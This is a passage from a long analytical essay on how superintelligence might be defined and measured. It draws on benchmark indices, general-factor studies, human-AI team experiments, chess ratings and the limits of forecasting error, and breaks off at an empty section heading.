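Suppose that a human expert and two AI systems take tests in coding, chemistry and running a long project, each marked out of 100.

| | Coding | Chemistry | Project | Average, equal weights | Average if the project counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| System X | 95 | 90 | 40 | 75 | 61 |
| System Y | 90 | 85 | 80 | 85 | 83 |

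System X shows *jaggedness*, meaning that it is far above people on some tasks and below them on others. If the three tests count equally, it beats the expert by 75 to 70. If the project counts for 60% and coding and chemistry for 20% each, it loses by 61 to 70. With coding and chemistry weighted equally, X wins if the project counts for less than three-sevenths of the total, or about 43%. The scores don't determine how much the project should count. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe this situation correctly for X.

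System Y beats the expert on every test, so it wins whatever the weights are. This is called dominance, and it does not require a single score or marks that are comparable across tests. Suppose a more generous examiner gives the expert 90 for the project and Y 95, but still gives X only 40. The expert's equal-weight average rises to 76.7, now above X's 75. Y still dominates the expert, because dominance depends only on the candidates' order on each test.

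X and Y are harder to compare, because X is better at coding and chemistry and Y is better at running the project. X scores higher overall only if the project counts for less than a ninth of the total. Several machines could therefore each plainly outclass people without there being any fact about which of them is the most intelligent.

Strict dominance is a fragile test when the list of tasks is long. A machine that beat people at 990 of 1,000 tasks would fail because of the other ten. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows such exceptions, but someone still has to decide what counts as one task. If those ten tasks are broad, such as caring for a patient, a critic could divide each into 50 smaller ones. The machine would then lose 500 tasks out of 1,490, or about a third, even though its abilities had not changed. The AI Futures Project's list of remote-work jobs is one way to fix the count in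 advance. A defender can also ask whether the machine's failures stay rare under every sensible way of dividing up the work.

Superintelligence is a coherent concept if systems like Y are possible. Current measurements can show whether AI is becoming more like Y or more like X.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch reports 17 benchmarks in one place and 15 in another.

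Because the rankings agree so well, Epoch combines them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners often compare students who sat different exams. If one student took exams A and B and another took B and C, examiners can use their results on B to relate scores on A to scores on C. In the same way, Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if no benchmark includes both.

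Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best explain the published scores, and gives a range of plausible ECIs for each model.

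*Capability* in this formula is a single number because Epoch's researchers designed the formula that way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, describes it as placing models and benchmarks on "a single numerical scale". The index therefore cannot prove that capability is one-dimensional, but researchers can check how much information the assumption loses by comparing predicted scores with real ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that they match very well.

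The choice of numbers on Epoch AI's ECI scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It could have chosen 30 and 50 instead, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. A ten-point gap also means different things on different tests. By the ECI formula, it multiplies the odds of success (the expected score divided by the expected shortfall) by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. Epoch calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores.

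### What the components pick out

Epoch also examined its data with principal component analysis, which does not assume a single dimension. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Each later component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, that accounts for the most remaining variation. The first component would account for all the variation if every benchmark ranked and spaced the models identically, but only a small share if there were many unrelated benchmarks.

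In Epoch AI's data, the first component accounts for about half of the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it works much like a general score. The next component is only just distinguishable from chance. It gives positive weights to benchmarks in which models operate a computer or complete long tasks, and negative weights to benchmarks of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The analyst called the component "Claudiness" and linked it to Anthropic's decision to focus on coding agents.

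Many models had no scores on many of the tests, so the analyst estimated the missing scores from those of similar models. This probably makes the data look somewhat more orderly than it is.

Psychologists have long used the same kind of analysis on people. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this pattern with a single statistical quantity, the *general factor*. The first component usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether the general factor corresponds to anything in the brain or only summarises the results.

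Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied this analysis to language models. He collected results for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, coding and science. Among those 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. He compares this with an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, who found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. They preferred to call this factor "achievement" rather than intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge more than an ability to reason about new problems.

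The number of factors depends partly on which tests researchers use. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with the three that Burnell and colleagues found in a 2023 study: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It explains that psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most aspects of human ability, but nobody has yet done the same for AI.

In *AI Cartography*, the largest recent study, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard, using individual answers as well as total scores. They compared six theories about how the answers are related, including a separate ability for each benchmark and a single ability for all. They preferred a theory with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor was strong and stayed stable when they repeated the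 analysis with different samples of questions.

The general factor also grew reliably with model size, rising by about 1.05 units on the fitted scale for each tenfold increase. The same increase raised the separate factor for MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, by 0.52. For the other five benchmarks, the effect of size on the separate factor was between −0.08 and 0.13. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the effect of scaling is "a vector, not a scalar", because making a model larger improves some abilities much more than others.

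They also found signs of a trade-off. Models tuned to follow instructions in a chat format scored much higher on the factor specific to following instructions (by 1.82 units) and lower on the one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories (by 1.03). The tuning wasn't randomly assigned, so something else about those models could be responsible. But Kelly's argument about engineering predicts this kind of pattern.

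A general factor can be strong and still rank the best systems poorly. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by the general factor alone, after removing other influences on their scores. About 90% of the models in the top tenth of the leaderboard stayed in the top tenth, but only one of the models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Single-number rankings are therefore more reliable for separating strong models from weak ones than for identifying the best one, which matters here because the debate about superintelligence is mostly about the most capable systems.

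### Why the pattern might not last

Some of the agreement between benchmarks arises because later AI models are better at almost everything than models from several years earlier. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 11, shoe size and reading scores rise together because older children have bigger feet and read better. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks will tend to agree when they cover a wide range of release dates. Krakauer tried to remove this effect by comparing each model's score with the one he would expect from its release date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still higher than in people.

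Krakauer also compared groups of models from different periods on four benchmarks. The share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the seven that followed, and 64% among four models from after September 2024, when companies began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. He interprets this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, though he says the samples are too small to confirm it. With four models and four benchmarks, one unusual model could produce the whole effect.

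His other evidence for specialisation is weaker than it looks. After he subtracted the general factor from his five core benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the general factor is close to each model's average score, so the five scores left after subtracting it must sum to roughly zero. When five quantities vary by the same amount and always sum to zero, their average correlation is exactly −0.25, so the subtraction alone would produce about the average he found. The positive correlations that remained, between competition mathematics and hard science questions and between coding and school mathematics, are more informative, because the subtraction does not determine which benchmarks stay correlated.

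The agreement also arises because companies train their models in similar ways, using overlapping collections of internet text and aiming for good results on the same well-known tests. Krakauer points out that shared data could produce correlations even if the models had no general ability in common. A future system that learned mostly from simulations or robots, for example, might not follow the pattern.

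Epoch AI's analyst describes two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

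In the deep world, a company might reach superintelligence by improving one thing, and new abilities would come without anyone aiming for them. In the contingent world, it would have to pay for each improvement separately, and progress might stop if funding ran out. The analyst doubts that anything in principle would stop a company from covering every ability this way. So superintelligence does not depend on a general factor, although a cheap or sudden route to it probably does. Chalmers's argument about an intelligence explosion likewise works only if the abilities people care about increase with whichever ability amplifies itself.

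### Measuring jaggedness against people

A general factor among AI models is very weak evidence of how they compare with people. Suppose three models take the tests in coding, chemistry and running a project. One scores 50, 50 and 20, another 70, 70 and 40, and the best 90, 90 and 60. The scores on the three tests are perfectly correlated, so one component accounts for all the variation. Yet the best model is 20 points ahead of the human expert in coding and chemistry and 10 points behind in running the project. If all AI models share a weakness, it does not appear in the correlations between their test scores.

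*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tested whether a single scale could measure both people and AI models. The lab started from Epoch's method and added nine groups of people as test-takers, from average humans to committees of experts. A single scale failed because no one ordering of people and models fits the results of every test. Most people score nearly perfectly on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and close to chance on hard science questions, while many models do the opposite.

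The lab fitted a model with four abilities instead of one. It named them after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks), and legacy question-answering (measured mainly by older tests). This model was much better than a one-ability model at predicting scores the lab had held back.

At the end of August 2026, the best models were probably above every group of people on scientific knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the best model scored about 95% and experts in the relevant field scored 81%. Skilled non-experts scored 22%, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On agentic capabilities, the best models had just about reached the level of skilled generalists. On fluid intelligence, they were probably better than the average person but worse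 than experts. The lab thinks the science result has more to do with broad recall than with the ability to do research.

These are the best measurements of jaggedness relative to people so far, but they are rough. The lab had scores for only 6% of the pairs of test-taker and benchmark, so it had to add assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at all four abilities. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently from the others, and in those four the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence. The legacy tests provide almost no evidence about current systems because nobody had run them on the newest models.

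The lab extended the trends and estimated that models would match domain experts on fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and pass the top human performers by mid-2028. It assumed that recent progress would continue at the same rate, and the uncertainty range extends several more years. The lab made no forecast for the legacy tests. If the trends continue on the other three abilities, the best models will soon look more like system Y than system X. But Easwaran's prediction is about particular failures, which an average over many puzzles can hide.

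Benchmarks may also give a biased picture of AI's remaining weaknesses. The Epoch AI analyst suspects that a test attracts attention when the best models do badly on it. Researchers looking for failures will keep finding new ones, even if failures are becoming rarer. Tests that are easy for people and hard for machines can drop out of the debate once machines do well on them, which makes AI seem as jagged as ever. A better measure would fix the list of tasks before anyone saw the results, then record the share that people still do better.

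### When a single scale is necessary

System Y beats the human expert by 20 marks in coding, 15 in chemistry and 10 in running a project. Because Y leads in all three, we can call it better without adding the marks together. Measuring how far ahead it is overall does require adding them, and the result depends on how much each area counts and how the examiners award marks. Alexandr Wang's "1,000 times smarter" depends on the same choices. A ratio like this also requires a scale with a meaningful zero, which weight has and the ECI does not.

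Claims that intelligence will grow exponentially also require a single scale with measurable distances. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that a graph of an intelligence explosion needs intelligence on one of its axes. Someone who rejects the single scale can still predict that machines will overtake people at one task after another, but to claim exponential growth, they have to say what is growing. The AI Futures Project's definition also requires measurable distances, because it doubles the gap between the median and the best professional.

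"Greatly exceeds" is easier to define without a single scale, because the lead can be measured separately for each task in units that suit it. The lead might be the hours of work saved at the same quality in translation, the reduction in error in forecasting, and the share of games won in chess. A machine would greatly exceed people if its lead were large on virtually every task by the standards of that task. This still requires deciding how large a lead must be, but not converting leads on different tasks into a common unit.

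Forecasters of a rapid takeoff can measure the speed of AI research on one scale, without weighing different abilities against each other. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 250-fold speedup, for example, means that AI software would improve about as much in a day as it does now in eight months. This measures progress in only one field, though, and a system that achieved it might still be worse than people at running a hospital.

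## Which humans, with which tools, set the standard

Measuring a machine's lead over humans task by task removes the need for a common scale, but somebody still has to choose which humans to compare it with. Suppose examiners hide 100 faults in the plans for a bridge, and an AI finds 90 of them. A passer-by finds two, and the best engineer in the country finds 70. A team of ten engineers finds 85, and a large engineering firm using its usual software finds 96. The AI is far beyond human ability if the standard is the passer-by, slightly beyond it if the standard is the team, and short of it if the standard is the firm.

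*AI 2027* compares a system with the best person at each task, while Genewein and colleagues place AGI at the level of the median individual and ASI above large groups of experts. A system that only matched the relevant specialist in each field would fall between AGI and ASI and be hard to classify. It would have a wider range than any living person, since nobody is expert in law, chemistry and every other field, but it would not surpass the specialist in any of them. Genewein and colleagues think it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, though it falls below their own threshold for ASI.

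The standard also depends on which tools people may use. Banning all tools would be unreasonable, since even a brilliant engineer can't check a bridge without paper. But if people may use any tool, including the AI being tested, no AI can meet the standard, because a firm that has the AI can always match it. Genewein and colleagues describe an extreme case in which people could match a superintelligence on any task by first building one and then giving it the task. Under a definition that permits this, nothing could count as superintelligent, because each better machine would raise the standard it has to beat.

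### Ten years with the tools of 2010

Genewein and colleagues close the loophole by specifying the people, time and tools together. They suggest that an ASI should at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources of 2010. It should also be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more". The comparison uses the group's best performance, whether that comes from one outstanding member or a team of the ideal size, and members may come from anywhere in the world.

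"Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 people, so the group puts in at least 200,000 expert-years over ten years. With 50,000 people, it would be 500,000. These totals equal 5,000 to 12,500 careers of 40 years each. A machine ten times as fast would have to beat the group's result within a year. At the lower figure, that means doing the equivalent of about 550 expert-years of work every day.

How much those expert-years can accomplish depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel. Under Amdahl's law, if 1% of a job has to be done one step at a time, 20,000 people finish it about 100 times faster than one person, so their decade equals about 1,000 years of a single expert's work. If 10% has to be done that way, it equals about 100 years. The threshold is therefore much higher for cataloguing the effects of every human gene than for a proof that needs one new idea.

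The 2010 cutoff rules out today's AI, but the group has ten years to invent new tools. Researchers who started with the tools of 2010 had got as far as GPT-3 by 2020, and a larger, better coordinated effort might have gone further. Genewein and colleagues say that ten years would not be enough to build an ASI and then use it. They are very probably right, but this is a judgement about how hard AI research is, and if it were wrong, the definition would be empty again.

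Fixing the date keeps the standard from moving when people get better tools, but the standard can then fall behind what people can do. Biologists in 2010 had no AlphaFold, so a machine might predict protein shapes better than the whole 2010 group and still do worse than a student using AlphaFold on a laptop today. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think human ability comes mostly from tools, could accept that such a machine had passed the test but deny that it had surpassed people today.

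The demand for speed can't apply to every task either, since no machine can speed up a five-year drug trial. "Virtually all" tasks would have to exclude those that are mostly waiting, or the factor of ten would have to apply only to time spent thinking.

Nobody can assemble the 2010 group, because today's experts know what happened next. The nearest practical test would be to give a system only what people knew in 2010 and compare a year of its work with what a real field achieved in the following decade. Real fields are much less coordinated than the imagined group, so a system could pass this test and still fail the original. Even a famous success is hard to score. Genewein and colleagues list among recent AI results a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time. Nobody knows whether 20,000 coordinated mathematicians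 would have found it by 2020, since that many people have never worked on one theorem.

### When people no longer add anything

Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition with no date or deadline, which they call "human obsolescence". An AI would be superintelligent if it performed virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. This is nearly the same test as the one drawn from Narayanan and Kapoor's account of chess, with a large group instead of a single partner, so it closes the loophole even if people may use the AI itself.

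But it may set a much higher standard than the 2010 comparison does. Suppose an AI designs bridges that no firm could match unaided, but experienced engineers who work with it can still make the bridges 10% cheaper. The AI would fail the test, perhaps for decades, although most people would call it superhuman at designing bridges.

Some feeble systems, such as a program that predicts coin tosses, would pass the test unless it also requires that people without the AI do far worse than the AI. The test also has to separate thinking from information. A patient who says where it hurts will improve a medical AI's diagnosis however clever the AI is, but few would conclude that the AI reasons badly.

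Genewein and colleagues set the definition aside for another reason. They think it makes it easy to overlook that people would still have to use an ASI to produce things people find worthwhile, even if nobody could add any cognitive work to it. The label "obsolete" is misleading here, though the underlying test is sound enough. They kept the 2010 comparison, which is probably easier to meet and certainly harder to check.

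### Do people improve on the AI now?

Researchers already study whether people add anything, unlike the 2010 comparison. Suppose people alone score 60 on some task, the AI alone scores 80, and people using the AI score 75. The AI has helped the people, which researchers call *augmentation*. But the pair has done worse than the AI alone, so there is no *synergy*, which requires beating the better of the two. Human obsolescence means that no synergy remains and better teamwork can't restore it.

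Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined more than a hundred experiments, most of which used older, non-generative AI. They measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. On average, humans and AI together scored 0.23 lower than the better of the human or the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination scored 0.46 higher than people alone where people were better than the AI, and 0.54 lower than the AI alone where the AI was better.

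Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, with almost entirely different studies. They included only peer-reviewed papers that reported how people did alone and with the AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. By 26 October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI beat people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, which would raise an average score of 60 to about 65 if the standard deviation were 10.

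Only 171 of the effects came with a score for the AI alone. In those, the combination was worse than the better partner by 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52. The results varied widely between experiments, and more than 90% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation.

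These averages do not show that people have become obsolete. Someone who knows that the AI is better than she is can match it by copying its answers, so a team that scores below the AI has overruled it when it was right or misused it in some other way. The negative figure mostly measures how people with little practice handle a new tool. It is weak evidence about what the best-organised team could add, which is what matters for the obsolescence test. The method may also exaggerate the shortfall slightly, because it compares the team with whichever partner scored higher in the experiment, and that partner tends to have been lucky. Peer review takes time, so many of the AI systems in the sample were probably well behind the best available in October 2026.

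People who use an AI often do worse than the AI alone. This weakens the LessWrong critic's objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to compare AI with people who use AI, which was that such people keep up by construction. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which physicians reasoned through diagnoses. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who could not, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so it was a much higher standard than physicians using it. Physicians who had worked with it for years might have closed the gap. A hospital could close it at once by telling physicians to defer to the AI, but then they would not be adding much.

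For some years after a machine beat the world chess champion, the right people could still improve on machines. In 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both sides could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. Kasparov attributed their success to how well they managed the programs. As the programs got stronger, the human contribution shrank to almost nothing. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult programs, nearly all the top games now end in draws, so it is hard to tell whether the human partners add a little or nothing.

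### Mistakes that nobody can predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a standard based on efficiency rather than contests. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent *epistemically efficient* relative to you if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. It is *instrumentally efficient* relative to you if you can never think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chooses. An agent that is efficient in both ways relative to all of humanity, in every domain, is "almost surely superintelligent".

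The stock market is the model for the first idea. Share prices are often wrong, but hardly anyone can predict whether a large company's share price will be 10% higher or lower next month. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he loves Super Mario. The people selling to him have heard of Super Mario too, so the price already reflects it. Similarly, a superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun, but nobody should expect its guess to be 10% too low because it forgot that hydrogen is light.

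The second idea is modelled on chess. When Magnus Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, an ordinary player looks for what she has missed. Carlsen is efficient relative to her, but not relative to the program Stockfish, which can detect his mistakes. A player who is only slightly stronger than you isn't efficient relative to you, because you can still recognise some of their blunders.

Efficiency is closely related to human obsolescence. If someone knows that an AI's estimates always run 10% low, she can raise each of them by a ninth and do better than the AI, so people still have something to add. If no such correction exists for any of its estimates, people can't improve them by thinking about them. The two tests can still give different results, because an AI that never makes an error anyone could foresee might have more work than it can do, and people could help by doing some of it.

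The standard of efficiency relative to all of humanity needs no scale, date or particular group, since "all of humanity" includes every team and every tool people actually have. It also doesn't require an AI to outperform people. A perfect noughts-and-crosses player is efficient relative to everyone at that game, and an AI that equalled the best human strategy everywhere but never beat it would be efficient too. A single mistake that people can reliably predict refutes a claim of efficiency, but confirming the claim requires knowing that nobody, in any field, could find such a mistake. Arbital held that even modern chess programs, which are far stronger than any human player, were not efficient relative to humanity as a whole.

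One commenter on the Arbital page offered a proof that any superintelligence must be efficient. If people could predict an error in its estimates, the superintelligence could predict it too, since predicting errors is a task and it is better than people at every task, and it would then correct the error. The argument depends on the word "every". Bostrom's definition says "virtually all", which leaves room for a machine with a few blind spots that people can see and it can't. Kenny Easwaran expects AI always to have such failures.

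Another commenter objected that efficiency is sufficient for many of the things people worry about but necessary for almost none of them. Most discussions concern systems that are smarter than people in some ways, and being smarter in every way would not change the nature of the safety problem or the economic value. The concept's defender conceded in the same thread that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, and values it mainly as an answer to people who predict that a powerful AI will do something a clever teenager could improve on. That is a good use for the idea, but efficiency is a poor threshold for superintelligence, because a machine could cause every effect that Good or Bostrom had in mind without being efficient.

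### Corporations and states

If the standard is one person, superintelligence may already exist. The inventor Danny Hillis argued this in a 2019 talk, *Emergences*. He said corporations and nation states are far more powerful than individuals in some ways and much weaker in others, and already pursue goals that their founders, owners and staff do not fully share. A large company can follow every bill in Congress, which no lobbyist working alone could do. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research also counts democracies, religions and cultures, and dates superintelligence back thousands of years.

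Groups do things that no member could do alone. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* cites the essay *I, Pencil*, which describes the many separate skills that go into making a pencil. But Hillis himself describes groups as strong in some dimensions and weak in others, which falls short of Bostrom's "virtually all domains". Bostrom also excluded existing institutions when he defined collective superintelligence.

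Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives a fuller reply, arguing that a group's advantage over its best member depends on whether the task can be divided. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers because thousands of people can each work on a part. But a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 would not have played much better than its best player, and Kasparov beat a large online crowd at chess. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* adds that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. Companies also aren't efficient in Yudkowsky's sense. Arbital notes that a company's share price often jumps as soon as it dismisses a chief executive whom outsiders had long considered a bad choice.

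When only the best idea counts, adding people to a group helps slowly. Suppose each member proposes one idea, quality follows a bell curve, and the group always picks the best. The best of 100 ideas is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above it. The group also has to recognise the best idea. In 2016 AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators took for a mistake, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. A committee of professionals would probably have rejected the move.

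Groups can, however, sometimes do better than their best member. In the experiment reported in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), people worked out which letter stood for which number by proposing equations and getting feedback. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of people working alone. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) varied how many parts a problem had and how much the parts depended on each other. According to a summary by Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, teams were more efficient than the most efficient individual on complex problems but not on simple ones. Members presumably catch one another's errors. But groups of five did no better than groups of three in the 2006 experiment, so the gain came from having a few colleagues,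 and the result doesn't suggest that ten thousand would take a group far beyond its best thinker.

Teams of AI systems run into a similar limit. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) use the psychologist Ivan Steiner's classification of tasks. In a *disjunctive* task, one member must find the answer and the group must recognise it. In a *compensatory* task, the group averages its members' estimates so that errors cancel. They tested 13 small open models in teams of up to 30. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34% of the time, and at least one of 30 copies was right 54% of the time. Voting barely improved on a single agent, because the copies tend to agree on the same wrong answer. Teams that mixed different models did no better than their strongest member on disjunctive tasks, though a team of five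 small models made better rough numerical estimates than any of its members did alone. The models were tiny by current standards, and most of them had to answer before reasoning, so the study is weak evidence about what a million copies of a leading system could do.

Genewein and colleagues let a single ASI consist of millions of instances working in parallel, and they set the bar above large groups of experts partly to avoid having to settle where an individual ends and a collective begins. The group in their definition is better coordinated than any real company, so no existing corporation or state can meet the bar, and Hillis and Weyl would have to dispute how high it is. A looser comparison with "a large organisation" would bring back the problem of tools. Hillis described companies as hybrids of people and technology, with the technology making more and more of the decisions. A company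 in 2026 already uses AI, so anyone who takes one as the human standard has to say how much of that AI to exclude.

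## How much room there is above trained humans

Whichever people we compare it with, a machine can greatly outperform them only at tasks where much better performance is possible. A task's *headroom* is the gap between the best human performance and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, while long multiplication has a lot. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a large lead over humans in virtually all domains, so it can be met only if most of the work people care about has plenty of headroom. Nobody has measured headroom across a representative list of jobs, but a few tasks have scores good enough to use as evidence.

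### Chess ratings and perfect play

Chess players measure their strength in Elo points, a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, her expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and an 800-point lead raises it to about 0.99.

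Magnus Carlsen's rating has been about 2,840 in recent years, and Stockfish is rated about 3,650 on the lists that rank chess programs. Top programs hardly ever play rated games against people, so the two ratings come from separate pools of players and the gap of roughly 800 points is approximate. If the gap is right, Carlsen would score about one point in a hundred games against Stockfish, perhaps by drawing two and losing the rest. A strong club player rated 2,040 would do about as well against Carlsen.

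Ratings also have a ceiling. Nobody has proved what happens when both sides play chess perfectly, but most experts expect a draw. Suppose Carlsen could draw two games in a hundred against the best possible opponent. Then no program could earn a lead of more than about 800 points by playing him. Programs near perfection also draw with one another almost every time, and the formula turns a run of draws into equal ratings, so equal ratings don't prove that two programs are equally good. To reduce draws, organisers of computer tournaments often start games from lopsided positions.

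A system can also be much better than humans on average and still have a specific weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games of Go against KataGo, a program far stronger than any professional. Researchers had trained another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses. This revealed that KataGo misjudged groups of stones that formed a ring. Pelrine learned to exploit this error and did so without a computer's help during the games. KataGo's developers later trained it on such positions. Kenny Easwaran expects much more capable systems to have this kind of failure too.

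### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real tasks to resemble chess. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they name two tasks at which they think people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They make the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

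Both predictions are worded more narrowly than most summaries of them. To refute either one, an AI would have to beat experts by a meaningful margin, not just beat the average person. The persuasion prediction covers only getting people to act in ways that harm them, so changing someone's opinion does not count. Neither prediction has a date.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their predictions need sharpening. They are unsure how much allowance to make for well-known but minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion or poor *calibration* in forecasting (a well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time). They might not count a win that an AI got only because it never tired, so it is somewhat unclear what would refute the predictions.

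### The error that nobody can remove

They chose forecasting because it has irreducible error, which is easiest to see with the Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy. The score is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over many forecasts. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

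Suppose that in each of many elections the favourite has a 0.7 chance of winning, given everything anyone knows beforehand.

| Forecast for the favourite | Score when the favourite wins (70%) | Score when the favourite loses (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who says 0.7 is perfect and still scores 0.21. If q is the true chance and p is the forecast, the average score is

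q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If an event has probability q and a forecaster says p, the expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is irreducible, and the second is the forecaster's own mistake. When q is 0.7, a person who says 0.6 has an expected error of 0.22. A perfect reasoner would have an expected error of 0.21, and no amount of extra thought could lower it.

The lowest error a forecaster can expect depends on what they know, so extra information can reduce it. Suppose a better kind of poll divided the same elections into two equal halves, one in which the favourite's chance is 0.9 and one in which it is 0.5. Favourites would still win 70% of the time overall, but the best possible score would be 0.09 in one half and 0.25 in the other. The average would fall from 0.21 to 0.17, an improvement four times as large as the one perfect reasoning made over the person who said 0.6.

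Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and better polling is their example. In terms of the formula, they claim that trained teams have already made (p − q)² very small. They also have to assume that an AI will have no better information than those teams, which is the weaker part of their case. They think superhuman speed gains little in forecasting because the calculations are simple, but speed can also let a forecaster gather more information. A machine that reads 200 relevant documents in the time a person takes to read two knows more, even if both had access to the same library.

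Nobody can directly measure how close human forecasters are to the minimum possible error, because an election happens only once and its true probability, say 0.7, can't be observed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, use Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, because they can replay the same position as often as they like and see how often each outcome follows. They want to test whether AI can predict the effects of changing one thing. The same method could measure how far a forecaster's error is above the minimum, though only in a game.

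### Records that keep falling

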